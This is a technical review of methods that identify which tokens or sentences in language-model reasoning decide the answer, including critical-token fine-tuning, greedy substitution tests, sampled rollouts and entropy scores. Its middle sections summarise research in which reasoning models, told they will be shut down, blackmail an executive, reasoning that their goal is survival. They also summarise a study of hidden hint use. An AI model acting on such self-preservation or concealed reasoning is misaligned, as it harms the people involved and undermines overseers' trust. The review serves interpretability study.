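Ruan and colleagues found no systematic difference in entropy between critical tokens and the rest. The average was 0.196 for critical tokens and 0.211 for others in Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.705 and 1.671 in Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was larger in OLMo2-7B, where critical tokens averaged 0.973 and others 1.269. High entropy is therefore a poor guide to which tokens will pass this test.

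### Training only on critical tokens

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers by raising the probability of their tokens. Apart from scaling, it minimises

loss = −Σ m(t) log q(t),

where q(t) is the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of the example and m(t) is a weight. Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1. CFT sets it to 1 for critical tokens and 0 for all others. For Qwen2.5-7B, this leaves about 100,000 of the 1.3 million tokens in the training answers.

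Ruan and colleagues trained five models, each on its own correct greedy answers to GSM8K, and tested them on eleven sets of mathematics problems. They compared CFT with ordinary SFT, with DFT, which scales the weight of each token by its probability, and with two methods that select tokens by entropy or attention. The table gives the average accuracy over the eleven sets.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DFT | Entropy | Attention | CFT |
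|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 38.6 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.3 |

CFT had the highest average for all five models. Its lead over SFT ranged from 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern was similar with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and the lead ranged from 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

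For Qwen2.5-7B, CFT beat SFT on all eleven sets. The largest differences were on MATH, where accuracy rose from 47.3 to 59.8, and on college mathematics, where it rose from 15.4 to 30.1. Both are harder than the grade-school problems in the training data.

The Llama result is much weaker than its positive average suggests. CFT did worse than SFT on six of the eleven sets, including GSM8K itself, where it scored 55.6 against SFT's 57.2. CFT's average is higher only because of an eight-point gain on TabMWP, a set of problems about tables, and would be slightly lower than SFT's without it. The results have no margins of error, so a half-point difference could also be chance. When Ko and colleagues trained each of their models three times, the standard error on a single benchmark was as high as 1.5 points.

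One of the baselines for Qwen2.5-7B also looks suspicious, because the entropy and attention versions have identical scores on five of the eleven sets and differ by at most 0.3 points on the others. For OLMo2-7B, the same two methods differ by up to 10.7 points. Two models trained on different tokens should not score so similarly, so the two rows may come from nearly the same model. This doesn't affect the comparison with SFT, but it weakens the claim that CFT beats both alternatives by 3.8 points.

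Ruan and colleagues also used the trained Qwen models as starting points for reinforcement learning. The models that started from SFT briefly matched those that started from CFT on GSM8K, at around step 30, then levelled off. The CFT models kept improving after 90 to 100 steps and finished with higher accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH. They had higher entropy from the start, so they explored more varied solutions. Ordinary SFT on greedy answers makes a model more certain of nearly every token it already prefers, while CFT does this directly at fewer than a tenth of the positions. Training on a random selection of the same number of tokens might preserve the entropy too.

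### Stricter and looser definitions

Ruan and colleagues compared four definitions of a critical token on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Definition | When a token counts as critical | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Either substitute fails | 57.2 |
| Graded | Either substitute fails, with double weight if both do | 56.3 |
| Strict-2 | The second most probable token fails; no other test | 58.7 |
| Strict-3 | Both substitutes fail | 59.2 |

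Strict-3 is the default definition. In Maya's answer, "The" would be critical under the first three definitions because using "She" instead leads to a wrong answer, but it would not be critical under Strict-3.

Requiring two substitutes to fail makes the test less likely to label a harmless word critical by chance. Suppose that changing a harmless word leads the model to write a different continuation, and that 40% of such continuations end in a wrong answer. A test with one substitute would wrongly label the word critical 40% of the time, while requiring two independent substitutes to fail would reduce this to 16%. In practice, two substitutes at the same position may fail for the same reason, so the second one probably helps less than this.

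Every Strict-3 token also counts under Strict-2, and every Strict-2 token counts under Union. Accuracy therefore rises as the set of trained tokens shrinks. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the looser definitions dilute training with less important tokens. However, accuracy would also rise if Qwen2.5-7B simply benefited from training on fewer tokens.

The Graded version's result is hard to reconcile with their explanation. Graded trains on the same tokens as Union but gives more weight to those that also pass the strictest test. If those tokens are the most valuable, Graded should do better than Union, but its average is 0.9 points lower. Doubling some weights may have made the training steps too large, or the difference may be due to chance.

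The difference between Strict-2 and Strict-3 is also small. Strict-2 did better on five of the eleven sets, and most of the difference in the averages comes from college mathematics. Since Strict-2 needs only one continuation per position, it is probably the better choice when compute for labelling is limited.

### Training on numbers alone

Because most critical tokens are numbers, the much simpler rule of training on every number in the answers might work almost as well, and it requires no continuations. Ruan and colleagues tested this with two more versions, one trained on every number and the other trained only on the critical tokens that were numbers.

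For Qwen2.5-7B, training on every number gave an accuracy between those of SFT and CFT, so a simple rule about token type captures part of CFT's gain. Training on only the critical numbers was competitive with full CFT but didn't surpass it. For OLMo2-7B, training on numbers gave a modest advantage. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was harmful, with accuracy well below that of both SFT and CFT. Ruan and colleagues point out that words make up a larger share of Llama's critical tokens, so a number-only rule discards more of them.

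This control separates the substitution test from one of its obvious by-products, the selection of numbers. For Llama, the test evidently selects something more useful than numbers, but Llama is also the model for which CFT has almost no advantage over training on all tokens.

### Labelling other answers

The test can't label problems that the model fails to solve greedily, or answers that another model wrote. In both cases, the original token would need its own continuation, and that continuation might be wrong. Ruan and colleagues use a score instead:

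score = probability after CFT − probability before CFT.

CFT is meant to make a model more sensitive to critical tokens, so their probabilities should rise the most. The paper labels the 15% of tokens with the largest increases as critical, about twice the share that the test itself found in Qwen2.5-7B's answers.

With greedy decoding, this model failed to solve 1,459 GSM8K problems. It solved 1,334 of them when given up to 100 attempts at each, at a temperature of 1. Adding these answers to the training data raised the GSM8K accuracy of ordinary SFT by 1.8 points but lowered its average over the eleven sets by 0.4. With the same additions, the CFT average rose from 59.2 to 59.9. This suggests that the scores are useful, but Ruan and colleagues could have checked them more directly by scoring greedy answers and comparing the scores with the substitution test's labels.

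They also used Qwen2.5-7B's answers as training data for three other models. Two of these, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B, use the same tokenizer as Qwen2.5-7B, so the original labels still applied. For both, training on the labelled tokens worked better than training on the whole transferred answers or SFT on the model's own answers. Labels from a model's own answers worked better still.

Labels can carry over between models, which suggests that a token's importance depends partly on the text. For example, if an answer multiplies 4 by 2 and gets the product wrong, any model that continues from there is likely to get the wrong total. Other tokens may matter only for models prone to a particular mistake, which could explain why a model's own labels work best.

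OLMo2-7B uses a different tokenizer, so Ruan and colleagues labelled the transferred answers with the score. Ordinary SFT on these answers was 4.7 points worse than SFT on OLMo's own answers. Selecting tokens by score added 4.8 points, which made the result about the same as ordinary SFT on OLMo's own answers.

The last extension was to MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. Using the one-continuation test, CFT gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of 49.8%, compared with 46.4% for SFT. With LoRA, the gain was only 0.9 points. Multiple choice makes the labels less reliable, because a continuation that has gone wrong can still end with the right option by chance.

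### What training gains reveal about the labels

A gain in accuracy shows that training on the selected tokens was useful, but it is only indirect evidence that those tokens determine whether an answer is correct. CFT trains only on selected tokens, about a tenth as many as SFT, and using fewer tokens could help regardless of which ones are selected. The training answers already consist of the model's own first choices, and training on fewer of them may disturb the model less.

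A random mask of equal size would separate the two, but the main comparison doesn't include one. For Qwen2.5-7B, that would mean training on a random 7.67% of tokens, which takes no labelling. The entropy and attention methods are partial substitutes. Both did worse than SFT for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, so selecting a subset of tokens doesn't always help, but they may have picked worse tokens than a random mask would.

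*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) includes such a control. Its method leaves out tokens where training is likely to reduce the model's variety or move it too far from its starting point. The control drops a random 10% of tokens instead and keeps all other settings the same. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy on AIME problems was 45.7% with the chosen mask and 35.0% with the random one. On AMC, an easier competition, the figures were 68.9% and 66.0%. The choice of tokens clearly mattered in this experiment. However, the random mask keeps 90% of the tokens, so the result doesn't show how well a model would do if trained on a random tenth.

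The main comparison also lacks a version that selects tokens with 64 rollouts, so we can't tell whether the greedy test's labels are as useful as labels from 64 rollouts. Adding that version is feasible. If 64 rollouts take 32 times as long as the greedy test, scanning all of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers would take about four days on the same eight GPUs.

Sampled labels can also be useful for training. Ko and colleagues used Cliff-DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 21,000 tokens at uncertain cliffs. The model's average accuracy was about two points higher than with ordinary DPO on complete answers, which used nearly two million tokens. We can't tell from these results which kind of label is better, because Cliff-DPO and CFT use different training methods and data. Both kinds can improve a model even though they define importance differently, so an improvement doesn't show which definition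 is right.

The Cliff-DPO results also suggest that bad labels have little effect on accuracy after training. One version trained on uncertain and sampled-off cliffs. Another added the deterministic cliffs, which are probably nearly all false alarms and made up 6% to 14% of the training tokens. With them, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.4 for Qwen3-0.6B. The Llama-3.1-8B result alone would suggest that the doubtful labels helped.

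As of October 2026, it appears that no one has independently replicated CFT or published a comparison of its labels with sampled ones. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists CFT among the methods that train only on critical tokens, alongside others that select them by attention or explainability metrics. Ko and colleagues' experiments don't include the greedy test.

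Comparing the greedy test directly with sampling would require no training. One could take 300 positions from greedy answers, half of them labelled critical, and sample 64 continuations after the original token and after each of its two substitutes. For 220-token answers, this would generate about six million tokens, roughly as many as a full scan of four answers. The results would show how often a token labelled critical has a large sampled substitution effect, and how often the test misses a token that has one.

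## What greedy tests and sampled estimates each measure

Ruan and colleagues claim that their greedy test has an advantage over 64 rollouts per token besides using less compute. They write that the 64-rollout approach relies on "statistical estimation rather than direct causal analysis", whereas their test changes a token and observes the result. If they are right, a sampled success rate is only a proxy for something the greedy test measures directly.

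### Causal effects and statistical estimates

The greedy test has two advantages over the prefix drop. First, it makes one explicit change, such as replacing "The" with "She". A prefix drop compares the token with a mixture of everything else the model might have written, which can hide large effects. If one alternative would raise the success probability by 0.30 and an equally likely one would lower it by 0.30, the two cancel out and the prefix drop is zero. Second, the greedy test has no sampling error, so it gives the same result each time apart from occasional rounding differences.

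An effect can be causal even if we estimate it statistically. A drug trial measures a causal effect because the researchers decide who gets the drug, and it needs statistics because patients vary. Sampling from a fixed prefix works the same way. The researcher decides which tokens come before the continuation, and the rollouts vary because the model draws later tokens at random. The success rate estimates the average effect of the researcher's choice over all the ways the model might continue.

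The chance of success after a token is the same whether the model sampled the token or a researcher inserted it. In other observational data, a hidden common cause can make two unrelated things occur together. Here, anything that influences both a token and the text after it is in the prefix or the model's weights, which the experiment holds fixed, and the random draw for each token is independent of the draws for later tokens.

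The criticism partly applies to Lin and colleagues' search, which looks for the point where success reaches zero and doesn't compare success before and after each token. But greedy decoding wouldn't fix that.

Ruan et al.'s method differs from a prefix-drop scan in two ways, because it compares the token with specific substitutes and continues greedily. A method can make either choice without the other. For example, Bigelow et al. and Pang et al. both substitute tokens and then sample continuations, so they measure the average effect of a specific substitution.

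### Equal effects with opposite labels

Greedy decoding follows only one of the many ways the model could continue, so a greedy test can give different labels to two tokens that affect the success probability equally. Suppose a correct greedy answer contains two tokens, and the success probability after each is 0.90. Replacing either one with the second most probable token at its position would lower that probability to 0.55. The table shows how the greedy test could still label the two tokens differently.

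| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability after the original token | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Success probability after the substitute | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Most probable next step after the substitute | Probability 0.55, always ends right | Probability 0.45, always ends wrong |
| Other next steps | Probability 0.45, always ends wrong | Probabilities 0.30 and 0.25, both always end right |
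| Result of the greedy continuation | Right | Wrong |
| Label from the one-substitute test | Not critical | Critical |

The substitution effect is −0.35 at both positions, but the greedy test gives 0 at the first and −1 at the second. The test has no sampling noise, so running it again gives the same labels. With 64 rollouts on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so sampling would almost always detect both effects and would usually give similar estimates.

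The greedy test can rank substitutes in the wrong order. Suppose a third substitute leads to the right answer with probability 0.40 and to two different wrong answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. It does more harm than the substitute at the second position, but its greedy continuation reaches the right answer.

Testing two substitutes per position, as Ruan and colleagues do by default, reduces false labels but doesn't eliminate them. If both substitutes lower the probability of success to 0.55, the test labels the original token critical only if both greedy continuations happen to reach a wrong answer.

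These disagreements should be most common when the success probability after the substitute is near 0.5. When it is close to zero or one, nearly all continuations have the same result, so the greedy one will usually match them. Ruan and colleagues don't report sampled success rates after their substitutes, so we don't know how many of their labels come from cases near 0.5.

Whether a greedy test or a sampled estimate is more useful depends on how people will run the model. If they always decode greedily, they will get the greedy continuation, so the average over sampled continuations is irrelevant. That continuation is only one of many that sampling can produce. If each of its 100 tokens has a probability of 0.95, sampling will produce that exact text less than 1% of the time.

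### Tokens that are nearly certain but indispensable

Substitution has an advantage over prefix drops when the model is almost certain to write the right token, because the averaging identity limits the size of a prefix drop to one minus the token's probability.

Judging by Ruan and colleagues' figures, this affects many of their critical tokens. Qwen2.5-7B gave its critical tokens an average probability of 0.905, so writing one changed the success probability by at most 0.095 on average. More than half must have had a probability above 0.8, or the average would be lower. At those tokens, even a scan with unlimited rollouts could not have found a change of 0.2, the threshold for a pivotal token in Abdin and colleagues' example. Llama-3.1-8B's critical tokens had an average probability of 0.525, which allows much larger changes.

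*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" strongly predicts the decision, since it goes with a rejection 99% of the time. But it has almost no prefix effect, because the earlier reasoning has already settled the decision and writing the sentence barely changes the chance of rejection. Replacing "no" with "yes" would probably reverse the result, so that token probably has a very large substitution effect.

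Sampling can also detect such tokens if the rollouts start from a substitute token. If the substitute is a wrong digit for the price of Maya's pens, 64 rollouts would all fail, as the greedy continuation does.

### How the choice of substitute affects the result

A substitution test measures the effect of the particular tokens substituted. Ruan and colleagues describe a token as critical if all "reasonable" alternatives fail, but their formula uses the second and third most probable tokens, with no minimum probability. When the model gives its top token a probability of 99.9%, the second most probable token may be a fragment that doesn't complete the word. If substituting that fragment leads to a wrong answer, the test shows that the model can't recover from text it would almost never write.

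A minimum probability, such as the 5% used by Bigelow and colleagues, would exclude these cases, but it would also exclude the near-certain tokens that prefix drops miss, like the 8 in Maya's answer.

Synonyms cause the opposite problem. In Ruan and colleagues' illustration, replacing "calculate" with "determine" keeps the answer correct, while replacing "consider" with "break" makes it wrong. The first result shows that two words are interchangeable, but another word in the same place might still make the answer wrong. Suppose an answer contains the phrase "3 fewer pens than Maya", and the next most probable words are "less", which keeps the answer correct, and "more", which makes it wrong. Under the default rule, "fewer" is non-critical because one substitute works, even though the answer depends on the direction of the comparison.

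Digits have no synonyms, so almost any substitute for a digit in a necessary calculation will fail. The labels are accurate, but they often show only that a correct calculation needs correct digits.

#### Text the model would have written itself

Macar and colleagues used whole sentences to test how much the plausibility of an edit matters. They gave reasoning models a scenario in which an AI system at a consulting firm reads the company's emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The models sometimes decide to blackmail him. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning that might discourage this, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern.

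They call an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to produce it at that point. They wrote some off-policy sentences by hand and took others from a different model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in another context. For on-policy edits, they sampled sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

The off-policy edits usually had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while some on-policy edits reduced it by up to 100%. The models continued as if nothing had changed after 24% to 28% of off-policy edits, compared with 11% of on-policy ones. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate how much the reasoning affects the decision.

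The pattern was different on mathematics problems from MATH, where the models ignored 32% of on-policy edits but only 9% of handwritten ones, although on-policy edits had a slightly larger average effect on the text that followed. The two kinds of edit differ in plausibility and also in how closely they depend on context. A sampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the preceding thought, while a handwritten one such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere.

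An unlikely substitute can therefore bias a token test in either direction, because the model's continuation may barely change or may become much worse. Publishing each substitute's probability alongside its label would show readers which results depend on tokens the model would almost never produce.

### Resampling whole sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model write a substitute instead of choosing one themselves. They work with sentences, which are long enough to express a complete step and far fewer than tokens.

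They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on ten MATH problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one wrong answer to each problem, and these answers averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For each sentence, they generated 100 rollouts starting just before it and 100 starting just after it. The rollouts after one sentence can double as the rollouts before the next, so this takes about 14,500 rollouts per answer. A scan with 64 rollouts at every token would take about 270,000.

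When the model starts just before a sentence S, it writes a replacement T, which may be a paraphrase of S. Rollouts with a paraphrase reveal little about what happens without the idea. Bogdan and colleagues therefore convert both sentences to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculate how similar they are. They keep a rollout only if the similarity is below the median for sentence pairs in their data. The importance of S is then

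importance(S) = D[ answers after a dissimilar T ‖ answers after S ].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

D[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(k) log(P(k) / Q(k)), with the sum running over all final answers k.

If the model gives the right answer 90% of the time after S and 55% of the time after a dissimilar sentence, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the importance of S is 0.55 × log(0.55/0.90) + 0.45 × log(0.45/0.10), or about 0.41. The divergence is never negative, so the score doesn't show whether S helped or hurt.

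Filtering out paraphrases of a sentence S serves the same purpose as blocking a token. Suppose the model expresses the idea in S 80% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time with it and 40% of the time without it. The success probability before S is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80, so writing S appears to add only 0.10. With the paraphrases filtered out, the difference is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. This is an average over the ideas the model might have written instead, weighted by their probability.

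The filter leaves only about 20 of the 100 rollouts in this example, and would leave about one if the idea were 99% certain. A named substitute works better in such cases because the researcher can insert it as often as needed. The median is also a relative cut-off, so half the sentence pairs used to set it count as dissimilar even if many of them mean nearly the same thing.

#### Plans and calculations

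Bogdan and colleagues sorted the sentences into eight types, such as retrieving a fact, calculating or checking a result. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model backtracked, had the highest importance. Sentences that retrieved facts or performed calculations had lower importance.

They also tried an older method that interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it give a final answer immediately. They repeated this 100 times per sentence and compared the answers from before and after the sentence. Calculations now had the largest effect.

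The two rankings differ because forced answering makes the model answer immediately after the cut, while counterfactual resampling lets it continue reasoning. With forced answering, the model can't do a calculation it hasn't reached yet, so the calculation itself brings a large change. With resampling, the model usually goes on to do the calculation its plan calls for, so the plan already accounts for most of the change.

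In the greedy token test, replacing a digit stops the model from correctly completing a step it was about to finish. Forced answering has a similar effect, but in the greedy test the model can continue after the substitution.

Final-answer digits are less of a problem for Bogdan and colleagues, because they stop once more than 98% of rollouts give the same answer. A token study could use a similar cut-off. Their result is limited mainly by its sample of 20 answers from one model and by their choice of problems the model often gets wrong. Plans may matter less for problems the model can solve in almost any way.

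### When the removed content comes back

If we remove a sentence once, the model can still bring up the same idea later. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time if it notices that it must convert hours to minutes, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. We remove the sentence that mentions the conversion, but the model mentions it later in 90% of rollouts. The success probability is then 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83. The measured effect of the sentence is only 0.90 − 0.83 = 0.07, although noticing the conversion raises the success probability by 0.70.

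Both figures are correct, and they measure different things. The sentence could have been left out at that point without much harm, but the idea had to appear somewhere in the output.

Macar and colleagues measure how persistently an idea returns and call this its resilience:

1. Cut the reasoning at the chosen sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the new sentence that is most similar to the original.
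3. If the similarity is above the median, cut the text at that new sentence and repeat.
4. Otherwise, stop. The score is the number of times the idea came back.

Counterfactual++, a stricter importance score, uses the same divergence as *Thought Anchors* but keeps only rollouts in which no sentence similar to the original appears anywhere after the cut.

They applied both measures to the blackmail scenario. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

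The ordinary importance score was similar for every type of sentence, but the stricter measures differed between types. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any type in all four models. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival mostly rationalise a decision that the model reaches by identifying leverage and making a plan, though they note that this isn't definitive evidence about the model's internal processes.

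The higher score for plans is less convincing, because the stricter measure selects rollouts by what the model writes later. Suppose the model blackmails the executive half the time, whether or not a particular planning sentence is present. A similar plan appears in 80% of the rollouts that end in blackmail and 10% of the others. If the measure discards every rollout with such a plan, 18% of the remaining rollouts end in blackmail. It would show a large effect for a sentence that had none, because rollouts without a blackmail plan end in blackmail less often.

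This selection makes the low score for self-preservation more persuasive. If statements about survival usually appeared alongside blackmail, removing the rollouts that contain them would have changed the blackmail rate even if the statements didn't cause the blackmail.

#### Influence spread over many sentences

An intervention on one sentence can also understate importance when the effect builds gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions where the hint increased how often the model gave the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

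They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first few sentences of that reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this, adding one more sentence each time. The share of continuations that chose the hinted answer rose as they included more of the reasoning, usually gradually rather than with a jump at any one sentence.

Searching such an answer for single influential sentences would turn up little, even though the reasoning as a whole changed the result. The same applies to tokens. If 20 tokens each lower the success probability by 0.03, together they lower it by 0.60, but none is close to the threshold for a pivotal or cliff token.

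### Banning a token everywhere

A more extreme intervention stops the model from ever using a token. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, a study of on-policy distillation, which trains a smaller student model to match a larger teacher on text that the student writes. For some tokens, which they call Rock Tokens, a large mismatch between the two models remains after training levels off.

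Jiang and colleagues tested 200 candidate tokens on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. They banned each token in turn by setting its probability to zero at every step, then measured the change in accuracy on MATH-500 and on the instruction-following test IFEval. Accuracy without a ban was about 75% on both. They call a token a Strong Pillar if banning it lowers accuracy by at least one percentage point and the drop is statistically significant at the 5% level.

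Seven tokens (3.5%) qualified on MATH-500 and three others (1.5%) on IFEval. The seven included "certain", "strategic" and "Initialize". No ban significantly improved results.

These numbers are no higher than chance would produce. Testing 200 tokens at the 5% level should give about ten false positives per benchmark, and no individual result remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on all ten significant changes being negative. If the signs were independent coin tosses, that would happen only about 0.2% of the time. But they aren't independent, because the comparisons on each benchmark share one baseline, as in Clarke and colleagues' study.

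Why the list has no digits is also hard to explain. Jiang and colleagues report that every digit from 0 to 9 is among the 100 main Rock Tokens, all of which should be in the pool of 200. A model that can't write the token for 2 should fail most problems whose answer contains a 2, which would lower its MATH-500 accuracy by far more than one point. The ban may not have worked as described, or the pool may have been different.

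Even a reliable ban on a token would measure something different from substituting it at one position. A ban removes every use of the token, including thousands that don't matter, and the model can adjust to its absence from the start. If "So" is banned, for example, the model can write "Therefore" each time. A token type can be replaceable in this way even though changing one occurrence would ruin an answer.

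In their study of job applications, Macar and colleagues measured the effect of recurring text another way. For each version of an application, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning and sampled one continuation from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and, for each group, averaged the change in the chance of an interview when the model wrote one of them. For one applicant, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance by 7.5 percentage points. For another, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered it by 5.9 points.

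One continuation per position gives almost no information about a particular sentence, but the errors average out over many examples. Researchers could use the same design to estimate the average prefix drop of a token type in normal use.

### Reusing the same random draws

Sampling gives an average over many paths, and greedy decoding gives a repeatable comparison between two paths. A test can combine these features by using the same random numbers for the original token and its substitute. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, show how to do this with Gumbel-Max sampling.

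At each position, the sampler draws a random number u(w) for every token w in the vocabulary, using a standard Gumbel distribution. It then chooses the token with the highest value of

log q(w) + u(w).

This selects each token w with probability q(w), so the output has the same distribution as ordinary sampling. But the randomness is separate from the model's probabilities, so a researcher can record it. After replacing a token, the researcher generates the rest of the answer again with the same u values at the same positions. To recreate these values, the researcher only needs to store the state of the random number generator at each step.

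The method keeps the original token at a later position unless the substitution has raised some other token's probability relative to the original's. Differences between the two texts therefore come from the substitution and its consequences, not from fresh random draws.

In one example, Llama 3 8B writes a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island. Chatzi and colleagues change her name to Maeve and regenerate everything after the first sentence. With new random draws, the wording diverges after a few tokens. With the original draws, the wording stays the same for another sentence and a half. The story then takes a different course and ends happily instead of sadly, even though the name seems irrelevant to the plot.

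They also changed random tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, using Llama 3 8B and Ministral-8B. For both models and every sampling setting they tested, the regenerated text was closer to the original on average when it shared the original's random draws than when it used new ones.

#### What shared draws would add to a token test

With a single set of draws, the comparison has the same form as the greedy test. Averaging the differences over many sets of draws gives the ordinary sampled substitution effect.

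The greedy test is the limiting case of sampling with shared random draws. At temperature T, Gumbel-Max sampling chooses the token w with the highest z(w) + T × u(w), where z(w) is the model's score for w and u(w) is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution. As T approaches zero, the random term disappears, so sampling chooses the token with the highest score. Sampling with shared draws at a normal temperature would therefore extend Ruan and colleagues' comparison from the single greedy path to many sampled paths.

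Pairing can also reduce the number of rollouts needed. Suppose a substitute lowers the success probability from 0.90 to 0.85, and every set of draws that succeeds with the substitute also succeeds with the original. The variance of the measured difference is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 per pair, compared with 0.2175 for independent rollouts, so pairing needs about a fifth as many rollouts for the same precision. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.55, pairing reduces the number of rollouts by at most about a third.

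The actual saving would probably be smaller, because it depends on the two continuations staying similar. Once they diverge, the same random numbers apply to different choices, and the continuations' outcomes become nearly unrelated. A substitute that makes the text one token longer can cause this by itself, since each later word is then sampled using the random numbers for a different position. The estimate would still be correct on average, but no more precise than with independent rollouts.

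Shared draws can also help determine whether a particular sampled answer would still have been right with a different token, which average effects can't show. But the result depends on the sampler. Chatzi and colleagues point out that different samplers can produce the same token probabilities but give different answers about what would have happened. The average substitution effect doesn't depend on the sampler in this way.

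Chatzi and colleagues suggest using the method to measure how much each part of an output contributes to its conclusion, but they don't try it. They mainly use it to test for social bias. They had the models generate fictional census records, changed a person's sex or race, and regenerated what followed. In Llama's records, men and women had the same median income, but comparing each original record with its regenerated version revealed a difference. Changing a man to a woman usually left the income unchanged or lowered it, while changing a woman to a man usually left it unchanged or raised it.

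Among token-scoring studies, *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* comes closest to testing token importance with shared random draws. It reuses random seeds, but to compare two ways of resuming the same text. A test of token importance would use the same draws to continue from the original token and from its substitute. It could generate new pairs of continuations without knowing the draws behind the original answer.

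## Scores that need no continuations

All the tests so far have the model write new text, even if only one continuation per token. Other scores use only the answer the model has already written. Running the model over that text once is much faster than having it write the text again.

### Entropy

Token entropy needs no extra passes, because the model already calculates next-token probabilities as it writes. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues argue that a minority of high-entropy tokens determine the direction of the reasoning, while most of the others follow that direction. The frequent tokens with the highest average entropy include "wait", "however" and "suppose", while those with the lowest are mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions.

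To test this, they used one temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 and another everywhere else. On AIME problems, lowering the temperature hurt accuracy more at the high-entropy positions than at the others. Raising it gave much better results at the high-entropy positions than at the others, where it could make the model start writing nonsense.

The nonsensical output suggests that many low-entropy tokens have large substitution effects. Extra randomness there makes the model write wrong digits and broken words, while several alternatives may be acceptable at a high-entropy position. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the low-entropy group has four times as many tokens.

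Wang and colleagues' main result is that reinforcement learning can work as well or better when it updates on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. They used DAPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and gives every token in an answer the same credit. Compared with training on all tokens, Qwen3-8B did about as well, Qwen3-14B scored 5.2 points higher on AIME 2024 and 4.8 higher on AIME 2025, and Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher. Training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

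Leaving near-certain tokens out of training shows which tokens are useful for learning, not which ones determine the answer. At a temperature of 1, the update to a token's own score z is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the token's probability. A near-certain token therefore contributes little to training, however much the answer depends on it, which explains why leaving such tokens out does little harm. It doesn't explain why leaving them out helps the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because training on low-entropy tokens reduces exploration.

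Entropy does limit how much a token can reveal about the result. Let u(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) be the uncertainty about whether a rollout will succeed. On average, seeing the next token reduces that uncertainty by

u(p(t−1)) − Σ q(w) u(s(w)),

and this can never exceed the token entropy. For the first word of Maya's answer, the entropy is 0.80 but the reduction is only 0.06, even though writing "She" lowers the success probability by 0.23. Most of the entropy at that position has no bearing on success.

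#### Planning words and opening words

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, question whether high entropy identifies the tokens that set a strategy. They collect phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, group those with similar meanings, and keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions. They count every token in a phrase from these groups, such as "let's try a different approach", as a planning token.

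Planning tokens had consistently higher entropy than other tokens, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. These findings can both be true because planning tokens are rare. For example, if planning tokens make up 2% of all tokens and four-fifths of them fall in the top 20% by entropy, they account for only 8% of that group.

This is evidence about the role high-entropy tokens play in the text, not about their effect on the answer. The method labels a common phrase as planning whether or not it changes the result. This distinction may matter, because sentences that set out a plan were among the most important in Bogdan and colleagues' rollouts.

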